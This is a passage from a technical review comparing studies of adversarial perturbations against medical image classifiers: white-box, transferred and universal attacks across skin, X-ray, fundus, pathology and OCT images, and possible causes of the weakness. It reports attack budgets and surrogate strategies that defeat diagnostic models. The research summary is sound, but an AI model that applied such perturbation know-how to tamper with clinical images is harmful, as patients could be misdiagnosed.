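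The effect of the perturbation budget strengthens this doubt. White-box attacks on convolutional networks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time, even as the budget increased 16-fold. Curl and colleagues take this as a sign that attack success and perturbation size measure different things. A simpler explanation is that most of the images were misclassified before the attack.

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on medical tasks and compared them. One was ZACH-ViT, a compact transformer that ignores the order of the squares an image is divided into. Each network had fewer than a million weights and learned from 50 images per class, and every experiment was run with five random seeds. They attacked the networks with FGSM and 10-step PGD at perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then averaged the scores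 over the four budgets.

The score is an AUC calculated at a threshold of 0.5 for yes-or-no tasks and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores of all classes) for the others. The last column shows each network's PGD score divided by its score on unaltered images, as a range across the four networks.

| Images | Metric | ZACH-ViT, unaltered | ZACH-ViT, PGD | Share of score kept, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
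| Skin lesions | Macro-F1 | 0.301 | 0.074 | 20–36% |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.813 | 0.231 | 21–38% |
| Abdominal CT | Macro-F1 | 0.388 | 0.051 | 12–29% |
| Breast ultrasound | AUC | 0.642 | 0.071 | 11–12% |
| Colorectal tissue | Macro-F1 | 0.461 | 0.127 | 21–32% |
| Blood cells | Macro-F1 | 0.597 | 0.125 | 17–44% |
| Retinal OCT | Macro-F1 | 0.304 | 0.011 | 3–18% |

Skin kept between the second and fourth largest share of its score under attack among the seven collections, depending on the network. OCT had the lowest PGD score with all four networks, but the OCT networks were poor even before the attack. Two of the four scored below the macro-F1 of about 0.25 that random guessing among four equally common classes gives on unaltered images.

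Skin therefore has no consistent rank for vulnerability. The skin collection was the most vulnerable with Curl and colleagues' convolutional networks and ranked in the middle in Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's study. In the older experiments, it was the most resistant to single-step FGSM and black-box PGD but the least resistant to black-box patches. Even a stable order would not be a ranking of specialties, because each specialty was represented by only one or a few collections, with different numbers of classes.

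### Stronger attacks and larger images

Some of the differences between collections in Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's results probably come from the weakness of the attack. They acknowledge that a short PGD attack is not a comprehensive test. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for ordinarily trained networks on similar collections, including colorectal tissue, chest X-rays, OCT, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound. With a budget of 4/255, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) fell to 0% on every collection, so OCT no longer stands out. Ma and colleagues' iterative attacks on skin, chest and retinal images likewise removed a ranking that a weaker attack had produced.

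A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels gives the attacker only 2,352 values to change, a sixty-fourth of the number at 224 by 224. It also lacks the fine detail that some diagnoses depend on, such as the pigment pattern of a mole or a lung nodule a few pixels wide. These effects could push robustness in opposite directions, and results from images this small can't show which is larger.

Wang and colleagues tested colorectal tissue at full size, using the 224-pixel patches that MedMNIST shrinks for its tissue images. Their patch-by-patch attack left no correct answers, but they tested no skin images. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* makes the tasks more comparable between specialties. It uses a yes-or-no question for each image type (malignant or benign skin lesion, pneumonia or normal chest X-ray, and whether diabetic retinopathy needs a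 referral) and attacks 128 images from each class. This removes differences in the number and frequency of classes, which complicate the comparison in both April benchmarks.

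## Perturbations passed between models and between image types

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the target network's weights. Such experiments can show recurrence but not perturbation transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model causes errors in another without being recomputed. Experiments on transfer range from pairs of networks that differ only in their random starting weights to pairs trained on entirely different kinds of image. Far fewer experiments have tested the latter.

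### Two architectures and no queries

Bortsova and colleagues studied transfer within ophthalmology, radiology and pathology, but did not test skin images. Their networks were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy that needed a referral in fundus photographs, 14 diseases in chest X-rays, and tumour in the centre of lymph-node patches.

They trained several copies of two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The attacker couldn't query the target or see its weights, so they had to compute the perturbation using only the surrogate. They also divided the training images in each specialty into two halves with no patients in common, so that they could train a surrogate on the same images as the target or on different ones. Each half held about 39,000 fundus photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 patches.

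The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels out of 255. The target and surrogate models were trained on the same images. The next table gives AUCs averaged over both attacks and both target architectures.

| Target started from | Surrogate started from | Surrogate's architecture | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
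|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random weights | Random weights | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random weights | ImageNet | Same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random weights | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
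| Random weights | Random weights | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random weights | ImageNet | Different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random weights | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When both networks had the same architecture and ImageNet pre-training, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 on fundus photographs, from 0.78 to 0.31 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.61 on lymph-node patches. When both started from random weights, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 on fundus photographs, from 0.75 to 0.48 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.41 on patches. Pre-training both networks therefore made the attack stronger on fundus photographs and X-rays but weaker on patches. Fundus photographs looked most vulnerable with pre-training, and lymph-node patches without it.

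In networks trained from random weights, shuffled perturbations of the same size lowered average AUC by no more than 0.01 in any specialty, so noise doesn't explain these networks' losses. Bortsova and colleagues did not run this control on pre-trained networks.

On fundus photographs, a target network's vulnerability depended on what it had in common with the surrogate, and the attack worked worst when only one of the two had been pre-trained. A pre-trained target kept an AUC of 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random weights, but fell to 0.00 when the surrogate was also pre-trained.

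Changing the architecture weakened the attack in every pairing, but sometimes only slightly. Perturbations transferred between two pre-trained fundus networks with different architectures still lowered the AUC to 0.24. The effect also depended on which network was used to compute the perturbations. In the supplementary results of Bortsova and colleagues, PGD perturbations computed on a pre-trained Inception-v3 lowered the fundus AUC of a pre-trained DenseNet-121 to 0.16, while those computed on the DenseNet lowered the AUC of the Inception network to 0.28.

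### Why lymph-node patches went the other way

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pre-training helped the attacker most where it improved diagnosis most. It raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for fundus photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, but not at all for lymph-node patches. Their explanation is that networks that benefit from pre-training keep more of what they learned from everyday photographs, and so end up resembling each other. Three specialties are too few to establish a correlation. The explanation also doesn't account for why pre-training reduced transfer between patch classifiers instead of leaving it unchanged.

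The supplement suggests that the two architectures arrived at the reversal differently. These are the AUCs on lymph-node patches under PGD, with a surrogate of the same architecture as the target:

| Target | Pre-trained surrogate | Surrogate from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, pre-trained | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Inception-v3, random weights | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121, pre-trained | 0.54 | 0.76 |
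| DenseNet-121, random weights | 0.73 | 0.34 |

For Inception-v3, the pre-trained target resisted the attack better than the target trained from random weights, and the surrogate's starting weights hardly mattered. For DenseNet-121, the attack was much stronger when target and surrogate had started in the same way, as on fundus photographs, but it transferred better between the two models trained from random weights than between the two pre-trained models. Each figure comes from a single target and a single surrogate, so another training run might have changed the pattern. When target and surrogate had different architectures, the reversal was slight, with an average AUC of 0.75 for pre-trained pairs and 0.71 for pairs trained from random weights.

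The reversal disappeared when Bortsova and colleagues trained the targets on small datasets. They trained each target on a tenth of one half of the images (3,906 fundus photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 patches) and the surrogate on all of the other half. The table shows the AUC before and after the attack for pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights.

| Both networks started from | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
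|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.88 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| Random weights | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.81 → 0.78 |

The pre-trained patch classifiers now lost 0.06, compared with 0.03 for those that started from random weights, so the attack barely worked on either. The cause of the difference is unclear because two things changed at once: the targets had fewer training images, and the surrogates no longer shared any images with them. Bortsova and colleagues could have separated the two changes by training pre-trained targets on a full half of the data and surrogates on the other half, but they did not run that test.

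The result for fundus photographs is much more striking. In the supplement, a pre-trained DenseNet-121 further trained on fewer than 4,000 photographs had an AUC of 0.87. PGD perturbations computed on another pre-trained DenseNet-121, trained on entirely different patients, reduced it to 0.01. A hospital that trains on a small private collection may therefore gain little protection if the attacker can guess which ImageNet network it started from.

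The attack barely affected the fundus classifiers trained from random weights, but their AUC was only 0.61, which makes them nearly useless for diagnosis. The patch classifiers are better evidence that networks trained from random weights on a small dataset can resist transferred attacks, because they were reasonably accurate before the attack and remained so under it.

### Surrogates trained on other patients' images

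In a separate experiment, all networks started from random weights and the targets learned from a full half of the images. Only the surrogate's training images changed. With the same architecture on both sides, the targets' AUCs were:

| Surrogate's training images | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The target's own images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
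| The same number of different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Half as many different images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Keeping the training images secret helped most on lymph-node patches, where it raised the AUC under attack by 0.26. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems rely less on public datasets and pre-trained networks if they can do so without losing much accuracy. They recommend this only as a supplement to explicit defences.

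They write that the benefit held for both architectures and both attacks, but the supplement contains an exception. For DenseNet-121 on fundus photographs, the AUC under PGD was 0.53 with a surrogate trained on the target's own images and 0.51 with one trained on the same number of different images. Under FGSM, it was 0.45 with either surrogate. The whole average benefit for fundus photographs at that training-set size came from Inception-v3.

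A surrogate trained on less data can produce a stronger attack. When a DenseNet-121 served as the surrogate for an Inception-v3 patch classifier, the target's AUC under PGD was 0.75 if the surrogate was trained on the same patches as the target, 0.71 if it was trained on different patches, and 0.65 if it was trained on half as many patches, also different from the target's.

In each specialty, both halves came from the same public collection, so the "different" images still resembled the target's in camera, scanner and staining. An attacker using images from another hospital would probably have a surrogate less similar to the target, but these experiments don't measure how much this would weaken the attack.

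### How visible the perturbations were

Bortsova and colleagues chose a budget of 0.02 because it was the largest that still looked subtle in all three specialties. By eye, they found the perturbations most noticeable on X-rays. Their computed measure, structural similarity, ranks the specialties differently. It equals 1 for identical images and falls as the local patterns of brightness diverge. The values for FGSM, averaged over the two architectures, are roughly:

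| Budget | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Fundus photographs changed most by this measure, although the researchers had found the changes most noticeable in X-rays when judging by eye. The measure may penalise grain in smooth areas that viewers hardly look at, such as the dark area around the retina. There is no accepted threshold below which a perturbation counts as invisible, and Bortsova and colleagues suggest that medical experts should judge the images without knowing which ones have been altered.

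The choice of attack also affects how visible the perturbation is. On fundus photographs, with an Inception-v3 as both target and surrogate, FGSM was more effective at a budget of 0.02, lowering the AUC to 0.29, compared with 0.51 for PGD. At 0.06, PGD lowered the AUC to 0.07 with a structural similarity of 0.82, while FGSM lowered it only to 0.30 with a similarity of 0.58. An experiment that used only FGSM would therefore overstate how much an attacker must distort the photograph.

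Ma and colleagues concluded that medical classifiers are easy to attack. Bortsova and colleagues object that an attacker without access to the target's weights must change an image visibly before the attack becomes very effective. They varied the perturbation size only on networks trained from random weights, and those results support the objection well. The objection fails for their pre-trained fundus classifiers, whose AUC fell to 0.00 under perturbations that left the photographs looking almost unchanged.

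### Transfer between skin classifiers

Finlayson et al. and Paschali et al. showed that perturbations transfer from one skin-lesion classifier to another. Bortsova et al. point out that both teams trained the surrogate and the target on the same images and used pre-trained networks. Those conditions helped the attacker on fundus photographs and X-rays, but nobody knows whether skin images would behave like those images or like lymph-node patches.

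Curl and colleagues also tested transfer on images of skin, tissue and retinas and on chest X-rays, but only between networks of the same family and within one dataset at a time. Perturbations passed between transformers succeeded 91% to 93% of the time on average. Among convolutional networks, attacks succeeded most often against Inception-v3 (81% to 82%) and least often against ResNet-50 (72% to 74%). These networks had not been trained on medical images, so they probably misclassified many of the images before the attack. The similar results across attack methods also suggest this. All six attacks that used a single surrogate had black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although they ranged from one-step FGSM to elaborate methods designed to transfer better. Only an attack that combined the gradients of several surrogates did better, at 92.3%, and its surrogates came from the same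 family as the target.

### One fixed pattern for many architectures

The perturbations described so far were each made for a single image. A universal perturbation is harder to transfer because the same pattern must work on many images as well as on an unfamiliar network. Hirano and colleagues adapted seven ImageNet architectures to each of three tasks: classifying skin lesions into seven classes, classifying retinal OCT scans into four classes, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each task, they computed patterns on Inception v3, added them to that task's test images, and ran the altered images through Inception v3 and the other six architectures.

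The next table gives the share of diagnoses that changed. The pattern's size was 4% of the images' average L2 norm for skin images and X-rays and 6% for OCT. The last column is the mean of the random-pattern rates that Hirano and colleagues report for the six other architectures.

| Images | Inception v3 | Inception v3, random pattern | Other architectures | Other architectures, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
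| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 14.1% | about 45% | 10% |
| Retinal OCT | 70.2% | 1.0% | about 2% | 1% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 2.4% | about 10% | 4% |

Subtracting the effect of random patterns leaves about 35 percentage points of transfer for skin, 6 for X-rays and 1 for OCT. By the 20-point margin used earlier as an example, the pattern transfers between skin classifiers but not between X-ray or OCT classifiers. This is the clearest difference between skin and other images in the transfer experiments, though it concerns transfer within each specialty.

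Hirano and colleagues suggest that patterns may transfer more readily on colour images with many classes. The number of classes doesn't fit the results well, because OCT has four classes and shows less transfer than X-rays, which have two. Perturbation size may partly explain the differences. The norms of the three patterns were about 3,430 for skin, 1,630 for X-rays and 905 for OCT, in the same order as the transfer rates. Colour images have three values per pixel, which accounts for some of the gap. If the greyscale norms refer to a single channel, the typical change per value was 6.6 grey levels for skin, 5.5 for X-rays and 3.0 for OCT.

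The patterns could cause errors in unfamiliar skin classifiers, but patterns designed to produce one chosen diagnosis did not transfer to other architectures. Hirano and colleagues computed one such pattern for Inception v3, which then classified 94.4% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under a random pattern. Other architectures classified about 10% of the same images as melanoma with the pattern added, the same rate as without an attack. Patterns that steered OCT scans and X-rays towards one diagnosis also had no effect on other architectures.

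This may be because the patterns push different networks towards different labels. The untargeted pattern computed for Inception v3 led it to label most skin images as actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, while the one computed for VGG16 pushed that network towards benign keratosis. On X-rays, the patterns pushed VGG16 towards "pneumonia" and VGG19 towards "normal" for most patients. Only about half of their diagnoses changed, because half of the test images already had the favoured label. An attack success rate of 50% in a two-class task can therefore mean that the classifier gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis, which makes it useless.

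### Patterns computed from everyday photographs

Hirano and colleagues changed the network but kept the type of image. Minagi and colleagues instead computed patterns on the medical network itself, using everyday photographs that they converted to greyscale for the OCT and X-ray classifiers. The network's diagnoses of these photographs are meaningless, but the algorithm searches for a single pattern that changes as many of them as possible.

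As described earlier, such patterns changed about 80% of an Inception v3 network's diagnoses on skin images and about 50% on X-rays. On OCT scans, patterns twice as large relative to the images changed about 60% of diagnoses when made from ImageNet photographs and about 40% when made from Open Images photographs. The network had been pre-trained on ImageNet but not on Open Images, so an attacker doesn't need pictures that the network has already seen.

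The chest classifiers labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm could change the most labels by pushing images towards "normal". When added to real X-rays, the pattern hid pneumonia but left healthy patients correctly diagnosed. Healthy patients made up half of the test set, which explains the lower result on X-rays. Minagi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do better by choosing photographs with a more even mix of labels.

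The same imbalance limited attacks that aimed for one diagnosis. Patterns from ImageNet photographs made Inception v3 classify 97.6% of X-rays as normal when that was the target, but only 60.0% as pneumonia when pneumonia was the target, compared with 45.0% under a random pattern. On skin images, patterns targeting melanoma made Inception v3 classify 97.1% of images as melanoma and ResNet-50 classify 96.0% that way. They had almost no effect on VGG16, which classified 10.5% as melanoma, compared with 8.8% under a random pattern.

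Minagi and colleagues repeated the untargeted attack on Inception v3 networks that had started from random weights, and doubled the size of the patterns.

| Images used to compute the pattern | Skin lesions | Retinal OCT | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| None (random pattern) | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

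Even at the larger size, photographs were much less useful than medical images against the skin and chest classifiers, which suggests that pre-training had helped the attacker. On OCT scans, photographs were just as useful as medical images. A pattern made from one kind of image can therefore work on a very different kind, even when the network has never learned from the first. Minagi and colleagues did not test patterns made from another specialty's medical images, such as a pattern made from skin lesions against the chest classifier.

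### Seven pathology foundation models

The strongest evidence that one fixed pattern can disable several networks comes from pathology. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, an earlier version of their work on UNI2-h, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven foundation models: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. They tested each model on the nine-class colorectal tissue task described earlier. Using UNI2-h alone, they computed a pattern limited to changes of 20 grey levels and added it to new patches.

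The pattern lowered accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath, although the attacker had used neither model. Accuracy with UNI2-h, which the attacker had used, fell to 12.27%, so a large part of the damage carried over, but not all. Random noise with the same limit had a negligible effect on all seven models.

The method targets the model's features rather than its diagnosis. At each step, the algorithm compares the features the model extracts from the original and altered patches, then adjusts the pattern to make them as different as possible. This requires no diagnostic labels. Because the pattern distorts the features, it harms any classifier that depends on them, whereas an attack on one classifier's decision boundary may not work on another classifier.

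Wang and colleagues also hid random parts of the pattern while computing it. When they calculated the gradient, they ignored the model's attention, the mechanism that relates parts of an image to each other. Without these two measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models. Damage to UNI2-h also kept growing with step size, while damage to the other models peaked at an intermediate step size and then declined. An attacker who tunes a pattern only on the surrogate may therefore pick one that transfers poorly.

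When Wang and colleagues switched between surrogate models every eight steps, a larger pool made the damage to models outside it broader and more even, but reduced the damage to each model inside. Using more images brought no significant improvement. A pattern computed from 900 patches did about as well as one from all 100,000.

Wang and colleagues infer that independently trained models have converged on a similar way of representing tissue. However, all seven models are vision transformers that divide an image into 14-by-14-pixel squares, and the patterns often show a visible grid that follows those squares. The attack may partly exploit this shared grid, in which case it would do less harm to a convolutional network or to a transformer with squares of another size. Wang and colleagues expect the attack to work on both but tested neither. They also allowed perturbations nearly eight times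 as large as the 2.6 grey levels that Bortsova and colleagues used.

Even a change of organ weakened the effect. Wang and colleagues added the finished pattern to patches from six other kinds of tumour, including bladder, kidney and cervical cancers. Accuracy fell by about 20% across the models, whereas on colorectal tissue it had fallen by 85 percentage points with UNI2-h. Both sets were microscope images of tissue with the same stain, so they differed far less from each other than a slide differs from a skin photograph.

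### From chest X-rays to everyday photographs

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* comes closest to testing transfer between unrelated kinds of image. Its abstract lists medical images among the sources of perturbations that fool networks "trained on entirely different domains". The medical experiments used about 10,000 chest X-rays and CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia. The targets were all ImageNet classifiers of everyday photographs. The paper includes no attacks on medical classifiers and no skin, pathology or retinal images.

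During training, the network that produces the perturbations, called a generator, receives an X-ray and returns an altered version within the budget. CheXNet scores both images, and training rewards the generator for a large gap between the two scores. After training, the generator alters everyday photographs in the same way, without any information about the classifier it is meant to fool. Unlike a universal perturbation, the change differs from one photograph to the next.

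The abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% with a budget of 10 grey levels. Rates that high come from generators trained on paintings, comics or photographs against ImageNet networks. With X-rays and CheXNet, the highest rate at that budget was 40.8%. The conclusion cites about 88% for X-rays, but with a budget of 32, at which noise alone changed 61% of the labels. The table gives the share of labels changed by the X-ray generator, with the share changed by Gaussian noise in brackets.

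| Budget, grey levels | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.8% (23.6%) | 22.0% (18.1%) | 20.5% (17.1%) |
| 16 | 62.1% (33.8%) | 34.5% (25.8%) | 31.8% (23.3%) |
| 32 | 88.1% (61.1%) | 62.2% (47.2%) | 59.5% (39.9%) |

The generator beat noise every time, but its advantage exceeded 20 points only on VGG-19 at the two larger budgets. On the other two networks, the advantage was 3 to 4 points at a budget of 10 and 15 to 20 points at 32, where the changes are easy to see. Gaussian noise may also be too weak a control, because most of its values lie well inside the limit, whereas a generator can push many pixels up to it.

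Perturbations also transferred less well when the generator was trained on X-rays than when it was trained on images with more texture. With the same surrogate, CheXNet, and a budget of 10, a generator trained on comics changed 48.5% of VGG-19's labels and 33.7% of ResNet-50's, more than the one trained on X-rays. If CheXNet began as an ImageNet network, as most medical classifiers do, it had more in common with these target models than their tasks suggest.

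These results support modest transfer from a radiology model to classifiers of everyday photographs. They don't establish transfer in reverse, and they involve only one medical specialty.

### From skin lesions to the other three specialties

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that computes a perturbation on a skin-lesion classifier and applies it unchanged to a classifier of X-rays, histopathology slides or retinal images, though one may exist elsewhere. Hirano and colleagues had most of what they needed for such a test. Their skin, OCT and X-ray classifiers used the same seven architectures and input size, and they had already computed a perturbation for each classifier. However, they applied each perturbation only to the type of image it was computed from.

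The related experiments support conflicting predictions about transfer between image types. Hirano and colleagues' X-ray pattern changed only about 10% of diagnoses when applied to a different architecture, even though the images, task and training data were the same. With a skin pattern, the images and task would differ too, so it might change even fewer. However, Bortsova and colleagues found by far the strongest transfer between networks that shared both an architecture and ImageNet weights, and Minagi and colleagues found that the images used to compute a pattern need not be medical. A skin classifier and a fundus classifier adapted from the same ImageNet network are therefore the pair most likely to share a perturbation, and a test on two unrelated architectures could miss transfer that occurs between more similar ones.

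## Why the weakness might be shared, and why it might differ

Researchers have attacked only some of the classifiers in each specialty, so any claim about the others has to rest on an argument. The usual argument is that skin-lesion classifiers are vulnerable because of a certain property, and that classifiers in another specialty share this property and so are vulnerable too.

Researchers can usually check easily whether two classifiers share a property, but showing that the property causes the weakness is much harder, because vulnerable networks also share many harmless properties. Some have varied the suspected property and repeated the attack, while others have only observed that the property and the weakness occur together.

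### Networks too large for the task

Ma and colleagues mainly blame the weakness on the size of the networks. ResNet-50 can sort photographs into a thousand categories, whereas a medical task may have only two. When they examined the network's intermediate layers, they found simple patterns for medical images and complex shapes for everyday photographs. They took this as a sign that the medical tasks didn't need such a large network.

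Ma and colleagues then measured how steeply the loss rises around single images. They moved each image in two directions at once, by up to 8/255 in each, taking one direction from the classifier's own gradient and the other from separately trained surrogates. The loss rose sharply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around everyday photographs. A steep loss is nearly the same thing as the weakness, because an attack works by raising the loss with a small change. The network's size would explain why the loss is steep, but they used ResNet-50 for every medical task, so they never varied the size.

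Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained five networks from random weights on chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), skin images (melanoma or not) and OCT scans (three retinal conditions or normal). Four were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. The fifth, CBR-LargeT, is a plain network with five convolutional layers. They trained each network ten times on different splits of the data, and average accuracy on unaltered images was between 95% and 98%.

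The attack was 20-step white-box PGD, which pushed each image towards the diagnosis to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table gives accuracy under attack at the perturbation budget where the networks differed most. The budgets are probably in grey levels out of 255.

| Images | Budget | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
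| Chest X-rays | 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin lesions | 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal OCT | 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that simpler networks are more robust. They advise medical users who can't defend their models against attacks to choose the smallest model that performs adequately.

The ResNet results only partly support this. The 8-layer ResNet did better than the 20-layer one on all three kinds of image, but there was no consistent trend beyond 20 layers. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points.

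CBR-LargeT had a much larger advantage, but it differs from the ResNets in more than depth. It lacks the shortcuts between layers that define a ResNet, and its filters are 7 pixels wide. Based on the published description, those filters contain about 8.5 million weights, probably more than an eight-layer ResNet has. CBR-LargeT is therefore the simplest of the five only when judged by its number of layers.

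The published accuracies also contain a likely copying error. On unaltered images, the four ResNets have the same average accuracies for skin as for OCT, to two decimal places. If one set is wrong, the networks may not have been equally accurate before the attack.

The effect of depth differed between specialties. After adversarial training, ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four ResNets on X-rays, with 82% accuracy under attack compared with 61% for ResNet-50. On OCT scans the order reversed, with 47% for ResNet-8 and 68% for ResNet-50. In pathology, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that BiT was about as fragile as ResNet-50, despite being larger.

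Hirano and colleagues found that universal perturbations worked on seven architectures, which suggests that architecture matters little. Rodriguez and colleagues object that all seven were larger than the medical tasks required. But an eight-layer ResNet still fell from 97% to 15% on chest X-rays. Excess size may therefore make the weakness worse, but it is a poor explanation for the weakness itself.

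### Features inherited from ImageNet

Developers in every specialty adapt ImageNet networks, so this property is widely shared. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers came from a small set of pre-trained ImageNet networks. The practice continues. *Mitigating Overfitting in Medical Imaging* (2025), on skin diagnosis, calls ImageNet pre-training a widely used baseline, and *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) uses ImageNet weights as a baseline for medical models. In the 2026 paper, pre-training on medical images beat pre-training on large general collections only when the medical images closely resembled those in the final task, which gives developers a reason to keep using ImageNet.

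According to Minagi and colleagues, this history could matter to an attacker because an adapted network stays close to the original, and a large one hardly changes. The adapted network may therefore react to medical images much as it does to photographs.

To test the role of pre-training, one study trained Inception v3 networks from random weights, using 300 passes through the data instead of 50. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same as with pre-training for OCT scans (95.3%, compared with 95.5% with pre-training) and X-rays (97.8% and 97.6%), but lower for skin images (79.2% and 87.7%). Universal perturbations computed from medical images still changed most of the skin diagnoses, so a network without pre-training can be vulnerable. However, this test used larger perturbations, so it doesn't show whether pre-training makes a network more fragile.

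Other networks trained from random weights failed too. Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNet-50 had less than 1% accuracy on X-rays under PGD, and the April 2026 networks described below failed almost completely on five kinds of medical image. None of these networks had ImageNet features, so those features can't be the general cause of the weakness.

Pre-training has more effect on what an attacker needs. Perturbations computed from everyday photographs worked less well against the skin and chest classifiers when these had not been pre-trained. Bortsova and colleagues found that pre-training also changed how well perturbations transferred between networks. Minagi and colleagues suggested pre-training on unlabelled medical images as a possible remedy but did not test it.

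### Predictive features that tiny changes can flip

The cause might instead be brittle features, which help predict a diagnosis but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues call these features nonrobust in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026). A robust feature still points to the same diagnosis after the most harmful change within the budget.

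The researchers used five MedMNIST collections: colorectal tissue, chest X-rays, retinal OCT, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound. On each, they trained three kinds of model from scratch, using the same convolutional architecture and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in all the main experiments.

The first kind was an ordinary network, free to use every feature. The second learned only from nonrobust features, which required a specially built training set:

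1. They took every training image that the ordinary network classified correctly and chose a class for it at random.
2. They used 100-step PGD to alter the image until the ordinary network assigned it to that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the random class and trained a new network on these images alone.
4. They tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

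To a specialist, the new training set would look like the old one with the wrong labels. A tissue patch that shows tumour might be labelled "fat". Because the visible anatomy no longer predicts the label, the new network can learn only from the small patterns that PGD added. If those patterns were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network would do no better than chance on real images.

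The new network scored well above chance on all five collections. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the nine tissue classes, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

The third kind of model relied mainly on robust features. Mouton and colleagues produced it with a form of adversarial training that rewards correct answers on unaltered images and similar answers after those images are perturbed. The table lists the model's balanced accuracy.

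| Images | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| Abdominal CT | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Under the same attack, the other two kinds of model scored no more than 0.04%. However, giving up nonrobust features lowered the robust network's scores on unaltered images. The ordinary network scored 88.55% on tissue and 82.90% on OCT, about 12 and 10 percentage points more than the robust one, which helps explain why networks learn nonrobust features. The main trends also held when Mouton and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 8/255.

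Nonrobust features are the best-supported of the three causes, because Mouton and colleagues manipulated which features the networks could learn. The relabelling experiment shows that these features exist in images from radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, and that they predict the diagnosis. The adversarial training is weaker evidence that these features cause the vulnerability, because it directly trains a network to resist attack and could increase robustness whatever the original cause.

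None of the five collections contains skin images, although MedMNIST includes a skin collection. The shared-cause argument therefore still lacks support for its first premise, that nonrobust features make skin classifiers vulnerable. The premise is plausible because *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the source of the method, found such features in everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for vision transformers, larger images and three-dimensional scans, but have not tested them.

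Nonrobust features may also contribute to errors without an attacker. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the ordinary network scored 24.89% on tissue and 27.72% on OCT, compared with 45.78% and 60.90% for the robust one. The robust network did no better on chest X-rays.

### Similar images with different diagnoses

The cause might also lie in the diagnostic task. A small tumour can change the diagnosis of a breast MRI while leaving most of the image the same, whereas a photograph of a cat rarely resembles one of a lorry. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, call this property label sharpness. For two images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1, they estimate it as

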